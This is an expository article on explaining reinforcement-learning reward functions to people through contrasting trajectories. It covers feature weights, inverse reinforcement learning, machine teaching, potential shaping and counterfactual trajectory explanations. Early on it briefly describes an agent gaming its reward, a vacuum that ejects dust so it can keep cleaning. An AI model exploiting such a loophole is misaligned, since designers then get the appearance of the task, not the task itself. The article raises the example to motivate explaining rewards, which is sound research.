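# Explaining a reinforcement-learning reward function to people with contrastive examples

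## What it means to explain a reward function by contrast

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its own position and nearby objects, and takes an action that changes that state. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does, and training makes behaviour with high numbers more likely. Explaining a reward function by contrast means showing a person two behaviours that begin in the same situation, along with either the reward for each or which one the function scores higher.

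This section also uses terms from the standard framework, which is summarised in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Many studies of explanation also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the number of steps taken. The reward weights determine how much each feature counts.

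*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a delivery robot that makes a good running example. The robot has to bring a package to a destination. The reward weights are −1 for each action and a further −3 for crossing a mud patch. (This version leaves out the paper's battery recharge station, which has a positive weight.) Suppose the direct route takes four actions and crosses one mud patch. Without discounting, its total reward is −4 − 3 = −7. A detour around the mud that takes two more actions has a total reward of −6, so the robot takes the detour. If the only detour takes four more actions, its total reward is −8, and the robot drives through the mud.

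### What is rewarded and what the agent does

Explaining the robot's policy means saying where it turns, while explaining its reward function means saying that the penalty for a mud patch equals the penalty for three actions. Someone who knows the weights can in principle work out the route on any map, but the route on one map does not determine the weights, because a robot with a mud penalty of 30 would make the same two-action detour.

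Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give two reasons to examine the reward function itself. The first is that an objective may be simpler than the means of achieving it. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who can predict that a friend driving him through an unfamiliar city will reach the airport, even though he cannot predict any of the turns. They expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable, though that is a conjecture, and they grant that human objectives are too complicated to write down by hand. The second reason is that when an agent does badly after training on a learned reward function, people often cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the function was wrong or training found a poor policy for a good one.

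Good behaviour can be just as uninformative about the reward function. In one experiment, Michaud and colleagues built a small grid environment in which an agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network to predict this reward from examples of expert behaviour, but it learned to output roughly 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 whenever none was. This rule matches the true reward as long as there is only one block and the agent covers it on arrival. The researchers confirmed the fault with hand-made inputs, finding that the network's output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal. Yet policies trained on the faulty function earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct one, even in a new environment with two goals. The fault would matter in another environment they described, which contains an object that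 removes all the goal blocks. The faulty function would reward the agent for reaching that object even though the agent would earn no true reward, and watching the agent in the original environment would not reveal this problem.

The experiment also shows that some differences between reward functions don't change behavior. If the delivery robot's penalties were 2 per action and 6 for mud, it would take exactly the same routes. Michaud and colleagues mention a less obvious case, potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state, and the best policy stays the same. To predict the robot, a person needs to know that the penalty for mud is three times the penalty for an action, while the absolute numbers matter much less.

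### Why people need the explanation

Designers can write a reward function by hand for a game with a score, but this is much harder for driving or housework, and a handwritten function may contain a loophole. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. For these reasons, researchers often have the agent learn its reward function from people. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function for which that behaviour is optimal. Other methods ask people which of two trajectories they prefer and fit a function to the answers. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, note that developers have also applied preference-based methods to large language models, and that neither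 family of methods reliably recovers what people value.

A learned reward function can be wrong because it rewards a correlate of the thing that matters. Michaud and colleagues describe an agent that learns from human drivers. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, and the agent learns to reward braking when the light is on. Drivers don't brake because of the light, and a policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

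Demonstrations can also fail to show something the person cares about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so her movements pass a laptop at varying distances, even though she cares about it. In the paper's model, each feature has a weight for how much the person values it and a separate attention parameter for how consistently her demonstrations reflect it. If attention to a feature is near zero, every possible weight fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the feature or just wasn't attending to it.

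Merker and colleagues had the robot look for features that varied widely across demonstrations, name them in a sentence ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and request more demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative corrections after such a sentence than with no guidance or after only watching the robot. The explanation was verbal and concerned the robot's uncertainty, so the result supports the need for explanation but does not show whether contrasts are a good way to provide it.

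According to *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021), a person teaching an agent does so best if she keeps track of what it currently believes about the reward, which may be more than a person can manage unaided. Other people need to predict the agent's behavior without ever correcting it. Lee and colleagues mention an engineer who certifies a delivery robot and wants to know how it balances efficiency against safety, and the owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how much clutter it will tolerate. According to *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), only a handful of works had tried to make learned reward functions understandable, while considerably more had addressed policies.

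### "Why P rather than Q?"

The case for using contrasts comes from philosophy and psychology. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and concluded that people rarely explain an event by itself. They explain why P happened rather than Q, even when nobody mentions Q. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil, following the philosopher Peter Lipton (1990).

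Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is that she leaves the door closed. It is a bad answer if the foil is that she turns on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Lipton's general condition that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. A contrastive answer can therefore be much shorter than a complete one. If the question is why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", the answer can mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes.

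Lipton added that fact and foil need largely similar histories, since otherwise one does not know where to begin. Two trajectories from the same starting state meet this requirement by construction. When someone asks why the delivery robot went round the mud rather than through it, the explanation can leave out the destination, the package and the four actions that both routes require. The routes differ only in that one takes two additional actions and the other crosses a mud patch.

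Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every question has an implicit foil. In their view, people ask plain questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world, and typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. The disagreement matters less for a person whose robot has just surprised her than for one who wants a general picture of what the robot is rewarded for, since the second person may have no particular foil in mind.

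A foil also takes effort to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze with the help of a decision tree. The complete trees gave an action for every state. The contrastive trees gave an action only where the agent departed from a simple rule that participants had memorised, and otherwise indicated that the agent followed the rule. Complete trees generally worked better when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. This is evidence against contrastive explanations being better in general, but the participants had learned the foil for the study and were looking up moves, not trying to understand a surprising one. The trees also explained the agent's policy, not its reward function. The results are more relevant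 to the effort of remembering a foil than to Miller's claim about why people ask for explanations.

### Contrast and counterfactual

A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual. Miller uses "foil" for an outcome that might have happened instead of P, and "counterfactual" for a case in which a cause of P is absent. Narayanan and colleagues make the same distinction. For the delivery robot on the first map, driving through the mud is the foil to going round it. "If the penalty for mud had been only 1, the robot would have driven through" is a counterfactual, because it changes the cause of the detour.

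Counterfactual explanations became popular in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from labelled examples. In that setting, they identify the smallest change to an input that would change the output. For example, they can show a rejected loan applicant what to change so that the next application succeeds. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this definition does not transfer to reinforcement learning, because an agent's decision depends on more than its current state. They list five causes that one could vary: the state's features, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, outside events, and the social expectations placed on it. Varying these causes may change a single action, a plan or a whole policy. One of their examples is a car that fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front, but would have braked if it had preferred safety to speed.

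Their account also changes what makes a counterfactual useful, because the agent must be able to reach the counterfactual state as well as the state having similar features. In an interview with AIhub, *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin illustrated this with two chess positions. The second looks very like the first and would make a certain move the best one, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it from the first, so a player learns nothing she can act on. Wehner and colleagues generate whole trajectories instead of altering single states partly for this reason, since a trajectory that follows the rules of the environment is feasible.

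The preference among objectives is the closest of the five causes to the reward function. But the counterfactual about the car describes what the agent would do under different weights, whereas a contrastive example changes the behaviour and keeps the weights fixed.

Papers on reinforcement learning often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic review contrastive explanations under a separate heading, mostly methods that compare the consequences of two actions, but later list "contrastive" among the properties of counterfactuals. Lee and colleagues use "counterfactual" for the suboptimal routes that a robot could have taken, which Miller would call foils. Wehner and colleagues speak of counterfactual trajectories, with some justification, because they are explaining the reward function's output. The trajectory is the input to that function, so swapping one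 trajectory for another changes a cause. If the question is instead why the agent took one route rather than another, the same second trajectory is a foil.

### Four ways to convey a reward function

The most direct method is to state the weights, such as −3 for mud and −1 for an action. Sanneman and Shah see three difficulties with this. A long list of features is hard to keep in mind, features learned by a neural network may mean nothing to a reader, and someone who understands every weight may still be unable to turn them into a plan.

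A demonstration shows a person a trajectory as an example of the agent's behaviour, with no alternative to compare it with. The person infers what reward would make that behaviour sensible, and Lee and colleagues, like others, model this inference as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Sanneman and Shah suggest that demonstrations may suit cases where the features are hard to interpret, but in their 2021 paper they only propose an experiment to test this.

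Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output. For instance, a saliency map marks the regions of an image that the reward is most sensitive to. When Michaud and colleagues made such maps for a reward function trained on the Atari game Seaquest, the score display stood out most consistently. They caution that such techniques detect changes in the reward but don't predict how those changes affect behaviour.

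Contrastive examples show two behaviours side by side. In an example from Wehner and colleagues, one car trajectory goes straight on and earns +4, while another from the same starting point swerves towards the other lane and earns +2. The straight trajectory alone reveals little about the reward function, but comparing the two suggests that the function penalises swerving or closeness to the other lane. A reader would need another pair to tell which.

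The contrast in the car example is explicit because the learner sees both trajectories and both rewards. Lee and colleagues use implicit contrasts. Their method simulates what a person probably expects the robot to do and selects a demonstration that differs from it, but she sees only the demonstration. Someone who has watched the robot make a two-action detour might expect it to take a four-action detour elsewhere, and the method would then show her the robot driving through the mud. She has only one trajectory to study, but the method relies on a guess about what she expects. If she didn't expect the longer detour, there is no surprise for her to learn from. An explicit contrast doesn't rely on that guess, but it can still fail to answer her question if it shows a different alternative from the one she had in mind, as the answer about Elizabeth's door does.

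*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which a robot learns a person's reward weights by asking them which of two trajectories they prefer.

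## Theory: what a contrast adds to a demonstration

A viewer who sees the delivery robot drive round a mud patch can infer that the reward function penalizes mud, but not by how much. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning write such inferences as inequalities on the reward weights. The inequalities show how far a set of demonstrations narrows down the weights, and where a pair of contrasting paths can narrow them further.

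### From a path to an inequality

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, the reward for one step is w · φ, where φ lists the step's features and w lists their weights. The total reward for a path is w · μ, where μ adds up the features over all the steps, including any discounting. For the delivery robot without discounting, μ has two entries: the number of actions and the number of mud patches crossed. If the robot acts optimally, its path earns at least as much as any other path from the same start:

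w · (μ(path shown) − μ(alternative)) ≥ 0

Suppose the viewer knows that each action has a penalty of 1 and wants to find the penalty c for crossing a mud patch, so w = (−1, −c). When the robot takes a detour that adds two actions to avoid one patch, its feature counts differ from those of the direct path by (2, −1), so −2 + c ≥ 0 and c is at least 2. When it drives through one patch to avoid a detour that would add four actions, its counts differ from those of the detour by (−4, 1), so 4 − c ≥ 0 and c is at most 4.

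Bracketing an unknown value with examples is a standard technique in machine teaching, where a teacher who knows the answer picks the examples that will best help a given learner find it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner who has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if she can choose her own questions. A teacher needs only two, one just below the threshold and one just above. In the robot's case, the available maps limit how tightly examples can bracket c. If the robot takes an eight-action detour round three patches but refuses a ten-action one, c must lie between 2.67 and 3.33.

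Now suppose the viewer sees two routes on one map with their total rewards. The route through one mud patch takes six actions and totals −9, and the route around it takes eight actions and totals −8. Six actions account for −6 of the muddy route's total, so the mud accounts for the other −3, and c = 3. If she saw only which route scores higher, she would again know only that c ≥ 2, so the extra precision comes from the totals rather than from having two routes.

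Because she already knows the cost of an action, she could have worked out c from the muddy route's total alone. She needs the other route when the totals include something she doesn't know. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), the robot also earns 26 for delivering the package, which would make the totals 17 for the muddy route and 18 for the other. A viewer who doesn't know what a delivery is worth can't work out c from the 17 alone. But the difference between the totals is c − 2 whatever the delivery is worth, and since the difference is 1, c = 3.

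### The weights that remain

Each inequality rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin and keeps the half-space on the other side. The behaviour equivalence class of a demonstration is the overlap of these half-spaces, which is the set of all weights under which the demonstration is still optimal. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the class for a whole policy as well, using a result that Ng and Russell published in 2000. For every state s, every optimal action a and every other action b, the weights must satisfy

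w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the expected feature count from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A demonstration gives these inequalities only for the states it passes through, so it is usually consistent with more reward weights than the full policy is.

How many reward functions a demonstration leaves possible depends on where it starts. Brown and Niekum give the example of a grid with six cells, some white and some grey. The agent has to reach a terminal cell, and the optimal policy avoids grey. The agent's path from one starting cell shows that grey is no better than white, but not whether it is worse. The path from the top right cell narrows the possible reward weights exactly as much as the complete policy does.

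The smaller the region of possible weights that remains after a demonstration, the more informative the demonstration is. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes none of the inequalities, so researchers first fix the length of the weight vector. Lee and colleagues (2022) place the possible weights on the surface of a sphere, measure the remaining region by its area, and assume that a person with no information considers every point equally likely.

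With only two weights, the sphere is a circle and the area is an arc. Let a be the penalty for an action and c the penalty for mud. Before any demonstration, the whole 360 degrees are possible. The robot takes no needless actions, so a is not negative, and it takes the two-action detour, so c is at least 2a. These two constraints leave an arc of about 27 degrees. The robot also refuses the four-action detour, so c is at most 4a, which shrinks the arc to about 13 degrees. The pair of scored routes would leave a single point.

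Area can also be a misleading measure of how much remains to be taught. Suppose the robot is indifferent between two routes and someone demonstrates both. One demonstration implies that the first route is at least as good as the second, and the other implies the reverse, so the two routes must have equal total reward. With two weights, this determines their ratio. With three or more, a plane of weights still fits. Brown and Niekum point out that this plane has zero volume, so a method that chooses demonstrations by volume would stop there even though there is more to teach.

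### The alternatives a learner considers

With a demonstration, the learner has to think of the alternative in the inequality herself. A viewer who mistakes the mud for a wall compares the detour only with longer detours and with standing still. She can infer that actions are penalised and that a delivery is worth the trip, but she learns nothing about c. A viewer who realised that the robot could have driven through the mud would infer c ≥ 2 from the same video.

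Standard IRL algorithms generate alternatives by substituting a different action at each state on the demonstrated path, then assuming that the agent behaves optimally from there. Lee and colleagues defend this as computationally sensible, because deviating by several actions often adds only redundant inequalities. But they doubt that people go through a path state by state in this way, so their method simulates a person's expectations instead.

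How much an example teaches therefore depends on the learner as well as the example. Zhu and colleagues also illustrate this with a simpler problem, in which a teacher wants to convey the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough if the learner uses ordinary least squares. If the learner uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero, that point produces too small a slope, so the teacher has to choose a point off the line instead.

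A learner can also draw conclusions from demonstrations that the teacher chose not to give. Brown and Niekum built an algorithm that searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations are both optimal and a good choice for teaching. In one toy environment with orange, white and black cells, the algorithm is given a single path that fits many preferences among the colours. It favours the hypothesis that orange and black are equally good and both better than white, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown a different path. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, the algorithm learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a standard algorithm did. This kind of inference depends on the assumption that someone selected the examples to be informative.

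A contrastive example shows the alternative, so the learner doesn't have to guess it. If the example states only which path is preferred, without numbers, and the robot would actually take that path, it gives a single inequality. A learner who had already thought of that alternative would have got the same inequality from the demonstration. On this account, the contrast helps only people who would not have thought of the right alternative themselves.

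### Paths the robot would never take

A contrastive example can also compare two bad paths, which provides information that no number of optimal demonstrations contains.

Suppose the robot's streets have open manholes, driving into one subtracts h from the total reward, and on every map the robot can avoid them with at most ten extra actions. The robot always takes the detour, so a viewer learns at most that h is 10 or more. The demonstrations are identical on every map whether h is 50 or 500. Now suppose the viewer also sees two routes that the robot would never choose. One delivers the package in six actions but goes through a manhole, for a total of −6 − h. The other wanders for 106 actions, for a total of −106. The manhole route scores higher than the wandering route if h is 50 (−56) but lower if h is 500 (−506). Knowing which route scores higher is enough for the viewer to distinguish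 these two values of h, and the totals let her calculate h exactly.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about a reward function. It proves that optimal demonstrations leave the reward effectively unconstrained in states the agent never visits, except that entering those states must remain unattractive. A large reward in those states must therefore be offset by a large penalty for entering them.

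*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons between paths narrow the range of possible weights strictly further than unlimited demonstrations. Every inequality that follows from a demonstration also follows from a comparison between the optimal path and an alternative, and comparisons can also rank suboptimal paths against each other. The proof assumes that at least one such ranking does not already follow from the demonstrations. This excludes environments where comparisons would add nothing, so the strict improvement is less surprising than it sounds.

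Whether the difference between 50 and 500 matters depends on what the viewer wants to do. Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. If the robot will only work on streets with short detours, the viewer can predict it perfectly without knowing h. An engineer who certifies it for a new district, where avoiding a manhole may take 200 extra actions, needs to know h, because a robot with h = 50 would drive into the manhole. The area measure gives her little help. If the penalties for an action and for a manhole are the only two weights, the values of h between 50 and 500 span about one degree of the circle, so a method that picks examples by area gains almost nothing by separating them.

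### Scale and potential shaping

People can learn the scale of a reward function from exact reward totals, but not from demonstrations or plain preferences, which constrain only the ratios between the weights.

Noisy preferences are an exception, as Skalse and colleagues show. In a common model of human choice, people pick the better of two paths more reliably when the difference in reward is large. If a detour is worth −6, a muddy route is worth −7 and the model's noise parameter is 1, a person picks the detour 73 per cent of the time. Doubling every reward raises the figure to 88 per cent. Someone who knew the noise parameter and saw enough choices could therefore recover the scale, whereas a perfectly consistent chooser would reveal only the ranking. This helps an algorithm that learns from people, but is of little use to a person learning about a reward function. The function ranks the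 same pair the same way every time, so she has to see the numbers to know how large a difference is.

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, is harder to deal with. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced it as a way to give an agent extra guidance during training without changing the best policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop, because otherwise the agent could gain reward by going in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless more is known about the environment. The chapter *Reward Shaping* notes that the converse relies on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and that later work weakened this assumption.

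Without discounting, the effect on a path's total is easy to derive. A path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T collects the extra rewards

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If two paths have the same start state and the same end state, shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

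Suppose Φ is the number of actions still needed to reach the destination by the shortest route. For the two routes with totals of −9 and −8, Φ is 6 at the start and 0 at the end, so shaping lowers both totals by 6, to −15 and −14. The difference is still 1, and a viewer who knows that the penalty per action is 1 still gets a mud penalty of c = 3. If she tried to work out both penalties from the shaped totals alone, she would divide 14 by eight actions to get 1.75 per action, and then attribute 4.5 to the mud. She would think the ratio of the mud penalty to the action penalty was about 2.6, but the robot would still trade mud against actions at 3 to 1.

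The difference itself becomes unreliable when the paths end in different places, which easily happens with partial trajectories. Suppose two four-action stretches begin at the same place. The first takes the robot to within two steps of the destination without crossing mud, and the second wanders and returns to where it began. The original reward is −4 for each. With shaping, the first scores −8 and the second still scores −4. A viewer would conclude that the function rewards wandering, although a robot trained on it would deliver packages exactly as before.

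Discounting makes the condition stricter. The extra reward becomes γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where T is the number of steps, so two paths of different lengths no longer receive the same shift even if they end in the same state. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at the shared end, a six-step path gains 5.3 from the end state and an eight-step path gains 4.3. This difference disappears if the potential at the end is zero, which Skalse and colleagues require of terminal states, or if the trajectories continue forever. Shaping then changes the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves the converse. If two reward functions differ by a constant on all trajectories from some state, they are related by potential shaping, apart from changes to transitions that the agent can't reach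 from that state.

The safest contrast therefore shows the total rewards of complete trajectories, or of partial ones that end in the same state. Average reward per step is less safe, because an equal shift in two totals becomes unequal when divided by different trajectory lengths.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the exact return of every possible trajectory from the agent's starting states could not distinguish the reward function from versions of it shaped by a potential that is zero at those states. These versions share the same optimal policies, so the ambiguity does not affect predictions of what an optimal agent will do, but the person may still be wrong about why a particular step earned the reward it did.

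### Choosing a small set of demonstrations

Many demonstrations repeat the same inequality, so once a viewer has seen the robot take one two-action detour, another of the same kind adds nothing. In 2012, Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes proposed repeatedly adding whichever demonstration most reduces the volume of the remaining weights. Besides the trouble with ties, Brown and Niekum object that this method needs a stopping threshold for each environment, and that estimating volumes by random sampling fails when there are many features.

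Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, avoids computing volumes. It first computes the inequalities that define the behaviour equivalence class of the robot's whole policy and uses linear programming to discard those that follow from the rest. It then generates candidate demonstrations from every starting state and records which of the remaining inequalities each one implies. Finally, it repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, until all are covered. This greedy selection doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of demonstrations, but Brown and Niekum prove an approximation guarantee with a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, for several kinds of IRL learner and error-free demonstrations.

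The comparison of the two methods used 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features per cell. Each demonstration was a single state and the action taken there, and the learner was an IRL algorithm that found the most likely reward function. Set Cover Optimal Teaching selected 17.2 demonstrations on average and took about one second. The learner's policy then chose a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. The older method, with ten million random samples per volume estimate, took almost three hours. It selected fewer demonstrations, 8.5 on average, only because it stopped too early, and the learner then chose wrongly in 18.6 per cent of states.

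Set Cover Optimal Teaching is designed to teach the policy, so any weights that produce the right policy count as a success. It would not teach whether the penalty for a manhole is 50 or 500 on streets where the robot always avoids them. It also works within one environment, so a learner may do badly on the next map.

### Several environments and kinds of feedback

Larian and colleagues extended the method to four kinds of feedback, reducing each to the same kind of inequality between a better and a worse path. In a comparison, the learner sees any two paths, possibly from different starting states, and is told which is better. A correction pairs a path the agent took with an improved one from the same start. An emergency stop implies that halting was better than continuing. A demonstration implies that the path shown was at least as good as every alternative from its start. Contrastive examples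 are most like corrections, because their two paths also start from the same state.

To compare how much each kind of feedback reveals, the researchers generated random feedback on a small grid with two features and measured how much of the space of possible reward weights remained. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, the order was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. So paths with a common start eventually reveal more than demonstrations, but less than unrestricted comparisons.

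A further test varied the amount of feedback from 1 piece to 20, with 100 random draws for each amount. A single demonstration reduced the region to a thin wedge, and demonstrations stayed ahead at every amount tested. Comparisons caught up slowly and came close at 15 to 20 pieces, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much larger regions. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the amount of feedback grows, but this happened only when feedback was unlimited.

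Two features of this design favour demonstrations. First, the learner is an algorithm that compares the demonstrated action with every other action at every state along the path, so it gets many inequalities from a demonstration but only one from a comparison. A person who thinks of only one alternative to the demonstration gets one inequality from either. Second, the comparisons were random, and a teacher who knows the reward function can choose much better ones. In a later experiment with lava, random comparisons did worse than random emergency stops, because two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, while the stops tended to come just before the agent entered it. None of these tests gave the learner numerical rewards, so they don't measure the kind of contrast that gave c = 3 at once.

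The other extension concerns environments. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave weights undetermined if its paths never differ in the relevant features. If the only way to the destination is a muddy bridge, every delivery crosses exactly one patch of mud, so the mud cancels out of every difference between routes and c could be anything. A comparison with a route that starts on the far side of the bridge would involve the mud. This is one way unrestricted comparisons can reveal more than pairs with a common start. Feedback from a second map with a way around the mud would also constrain c. When the researchers sampled 200 layouts of a six-cell grid, some narrowed the weights to a thin wedge and others left a large region of possible weights.

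Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, therefore chooses environments before it chooses feedback. It repeatedly adds the environment that makes the most new inequalities available until all of them are available, then selects feedback within the chosen environments in the same greedy way. The researchers tested it on two sets of 50 environments, one of 6 × 6 grids and one of grids with lava. In the lava grids, the reward function had four features, with weights of −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to lava and −0.05 for each step. The researchers held out ten environments in each set from teaching. The comparison method drew the same amount of feedback at random across environments, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

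Success was measured by regret in the ten unseen environments, which is the reward the learner's policy loses relative to the best policy. With the new algorithm, regret was zero on the plain grids for all four kinds of feedback and near zero on the lava grids. Random teaching left substantially more regret on the plain grids and some on the lava grids. The algorithm also used fewer environments. On the plain grids, it used an average of 4.3 with demonstrations, compared with 5.2 for random teaching, and 6.3 with comparisons, compared with 7.2. On the lava grids, emergency stops needed 12 environments, more than twice as many as demonstrations. These results show that choosing varied situations matters for every kind of feedback, including contrasts.

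No people took part in either study. The learners are algorithms that draw every conclusion the feedback permits, the feedback contains no mistakes, and the teacher knows the true weights. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. Lee and colleagues suspected in 2021 that the demonstrations Set Cover Optimal Teaching selects would be hard for people, because the most informative ones are close to the point where the robot would change its route. A viewer has to notice that the robot would have gone through the mud if the detour had been slightly longer, and then work out what that implies about the penalty for mud.

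## Simulation: generating contrasting trajectories and testing them on a neural network

The maps in the previous section were small enough to work out pairs of routes by hand. A learned reward function may have no list of weights to consult and far too many possible trajectories to inspect, so an algorithm has to choose both the situation and the alternative. Michaud and colleagues had made their test inputs by hand. Wehner and colleagues wrote two algorithms to generate them and tested the resulting pairs of trajectories on a neural network that stood in for a person. They call these pairs Counterfactual Trajectory Explanations.

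*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, describes how people might use such pairs. An algorithm first learns a reward function from a person's demonstrations. The person then looks at pairs that show how the function scores behaviour, and gives new demonstrations where she disagrees with the scores.

### What a pair contains

A Counterfactual Trajectory Explanation consists of two partial trajectories and the average reward per step for each:

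{(t_org, r̄_org), (t_cf, r̄_cf)}

The original trajectory, t_org, is a segment of what the agent did. The counterfactual trajectory, t_cf, starts in the same state but continues with different actions. To generate such a pair, an algorithm takes a learned reward function, a policy trained on that function and one complete trajectory from that policy. It then determines where to branch off, what the agent does instead and when to stop.

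Wehner and colleagues use trajectories partly because comparing single states could miss behaviour that takes several steps. They show only one counterfactual per original so that a viewer can see more situations.

### Six criteria for a good pair

In the literature on counterfactual explanations, Wehner and colleagues found nine criteria for a good explanation. Three hold automatically when the counterfactual consists of legal actions, such as the requirement that it obey the rules of the environment. They turned the other six into numbers:

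| Criterion | What it measures | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Absolute difference between r̄_org and r̄_cf | High |
| Proximity | Distance between the two trajectories | Low |
| Diversity | Difference from the pairs already shown | High |
| State importance | How strongly the policy favours some actions in the starting state | High |
| Realisticness | r̄_cf − r̄_org | High |
| Sparsity | len(t_org) + len(t_cf) | Low |

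Proximity is based on the modified Hausdorff distance. For each step a of trajectory A, the algorithm finds the closest step b of trajectory B and averages these distances over the N_A steps of A:

d(A, B) = (1/N_A) Σ_{a∈A} min_{b∈B} dist(a, b)

It then does the same from B to A and takes the larger result. The test environment is a burning building in which an agent rescues people. In this environment, dist(a, b) adds 1.5 for each cell of distance between the agent's two positions, 0.5 if the actions differ, and a term for differences in which people remain and where they are. If the agent's positions are one cell apart, the actions differ and the same people remain in the same places, the distance is 2. The researchers adjusted the weights by trial and error until the distances matched their own sense of similarity, so another environment would need a new formula.

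Diversity adds up how far the new pair's length and starting time are from those of the three closest earlier pairs. It also includes a term for direction, which is whether the counterfactual scores higher or lower than the original. In the appendix of Wehner and colleagues' paper, this term gives a higher score to whichever direction has been rarer so far. The main text instead defines it as the fraction of earlier pairs with the same direction. Maximising that would reward repetition, so the appendix is probably correct.

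This measure doesn't account for which features differ between the trajectories. Ten pairs about the delivery robot could vary in length, starting time and direction but all concern mud, so the viewer would learn nothing about the penalty for manholes. The set-cover algorithms in the previous section avoid such gaps, but they require a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Wehner and colleagues' method requires only the reward function's outputs, so it also works when the function is a neural network.

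State importance is supposed to favour starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions, because the choice there is likely to matter. The paper calls its measure negative entropy, but the printed formula is

−Σ_a π(a|s₀) log π(a|s₀)

where π(a|s₀) is the probability of action a in the starting state. This is ordinary entropy, which is highest when the policy is undecided. Four equally likely actions give 1.39, while one action at 97 per cent and three at 1 per cent give 0.17. If the software uses the printed formula and maximises it, it selects the opposite of the intended states, which makes any result about this criterion hard to interpret.

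Realisticness is meant to favour counterfactuals that a policy trained on the reward function might produce, on the assumption that such a policy would score highly. Suppose validity has weight v and realisticness has weight r, ignoring the rescaling described below. A counterfactual that scores d more than the original adds (v + r)d to the overall quality, while one that scores d less adds (v − r)d, so together the two criteria favour counterfactuals that do better than the agent did. If the agent is optimal, no complete alternative can earn more in total, so a better-scoring counterfactual has to be a stretch that does well at first and worse later. A viewer who compares it with the original could wrongly conclude that the agent made an error.

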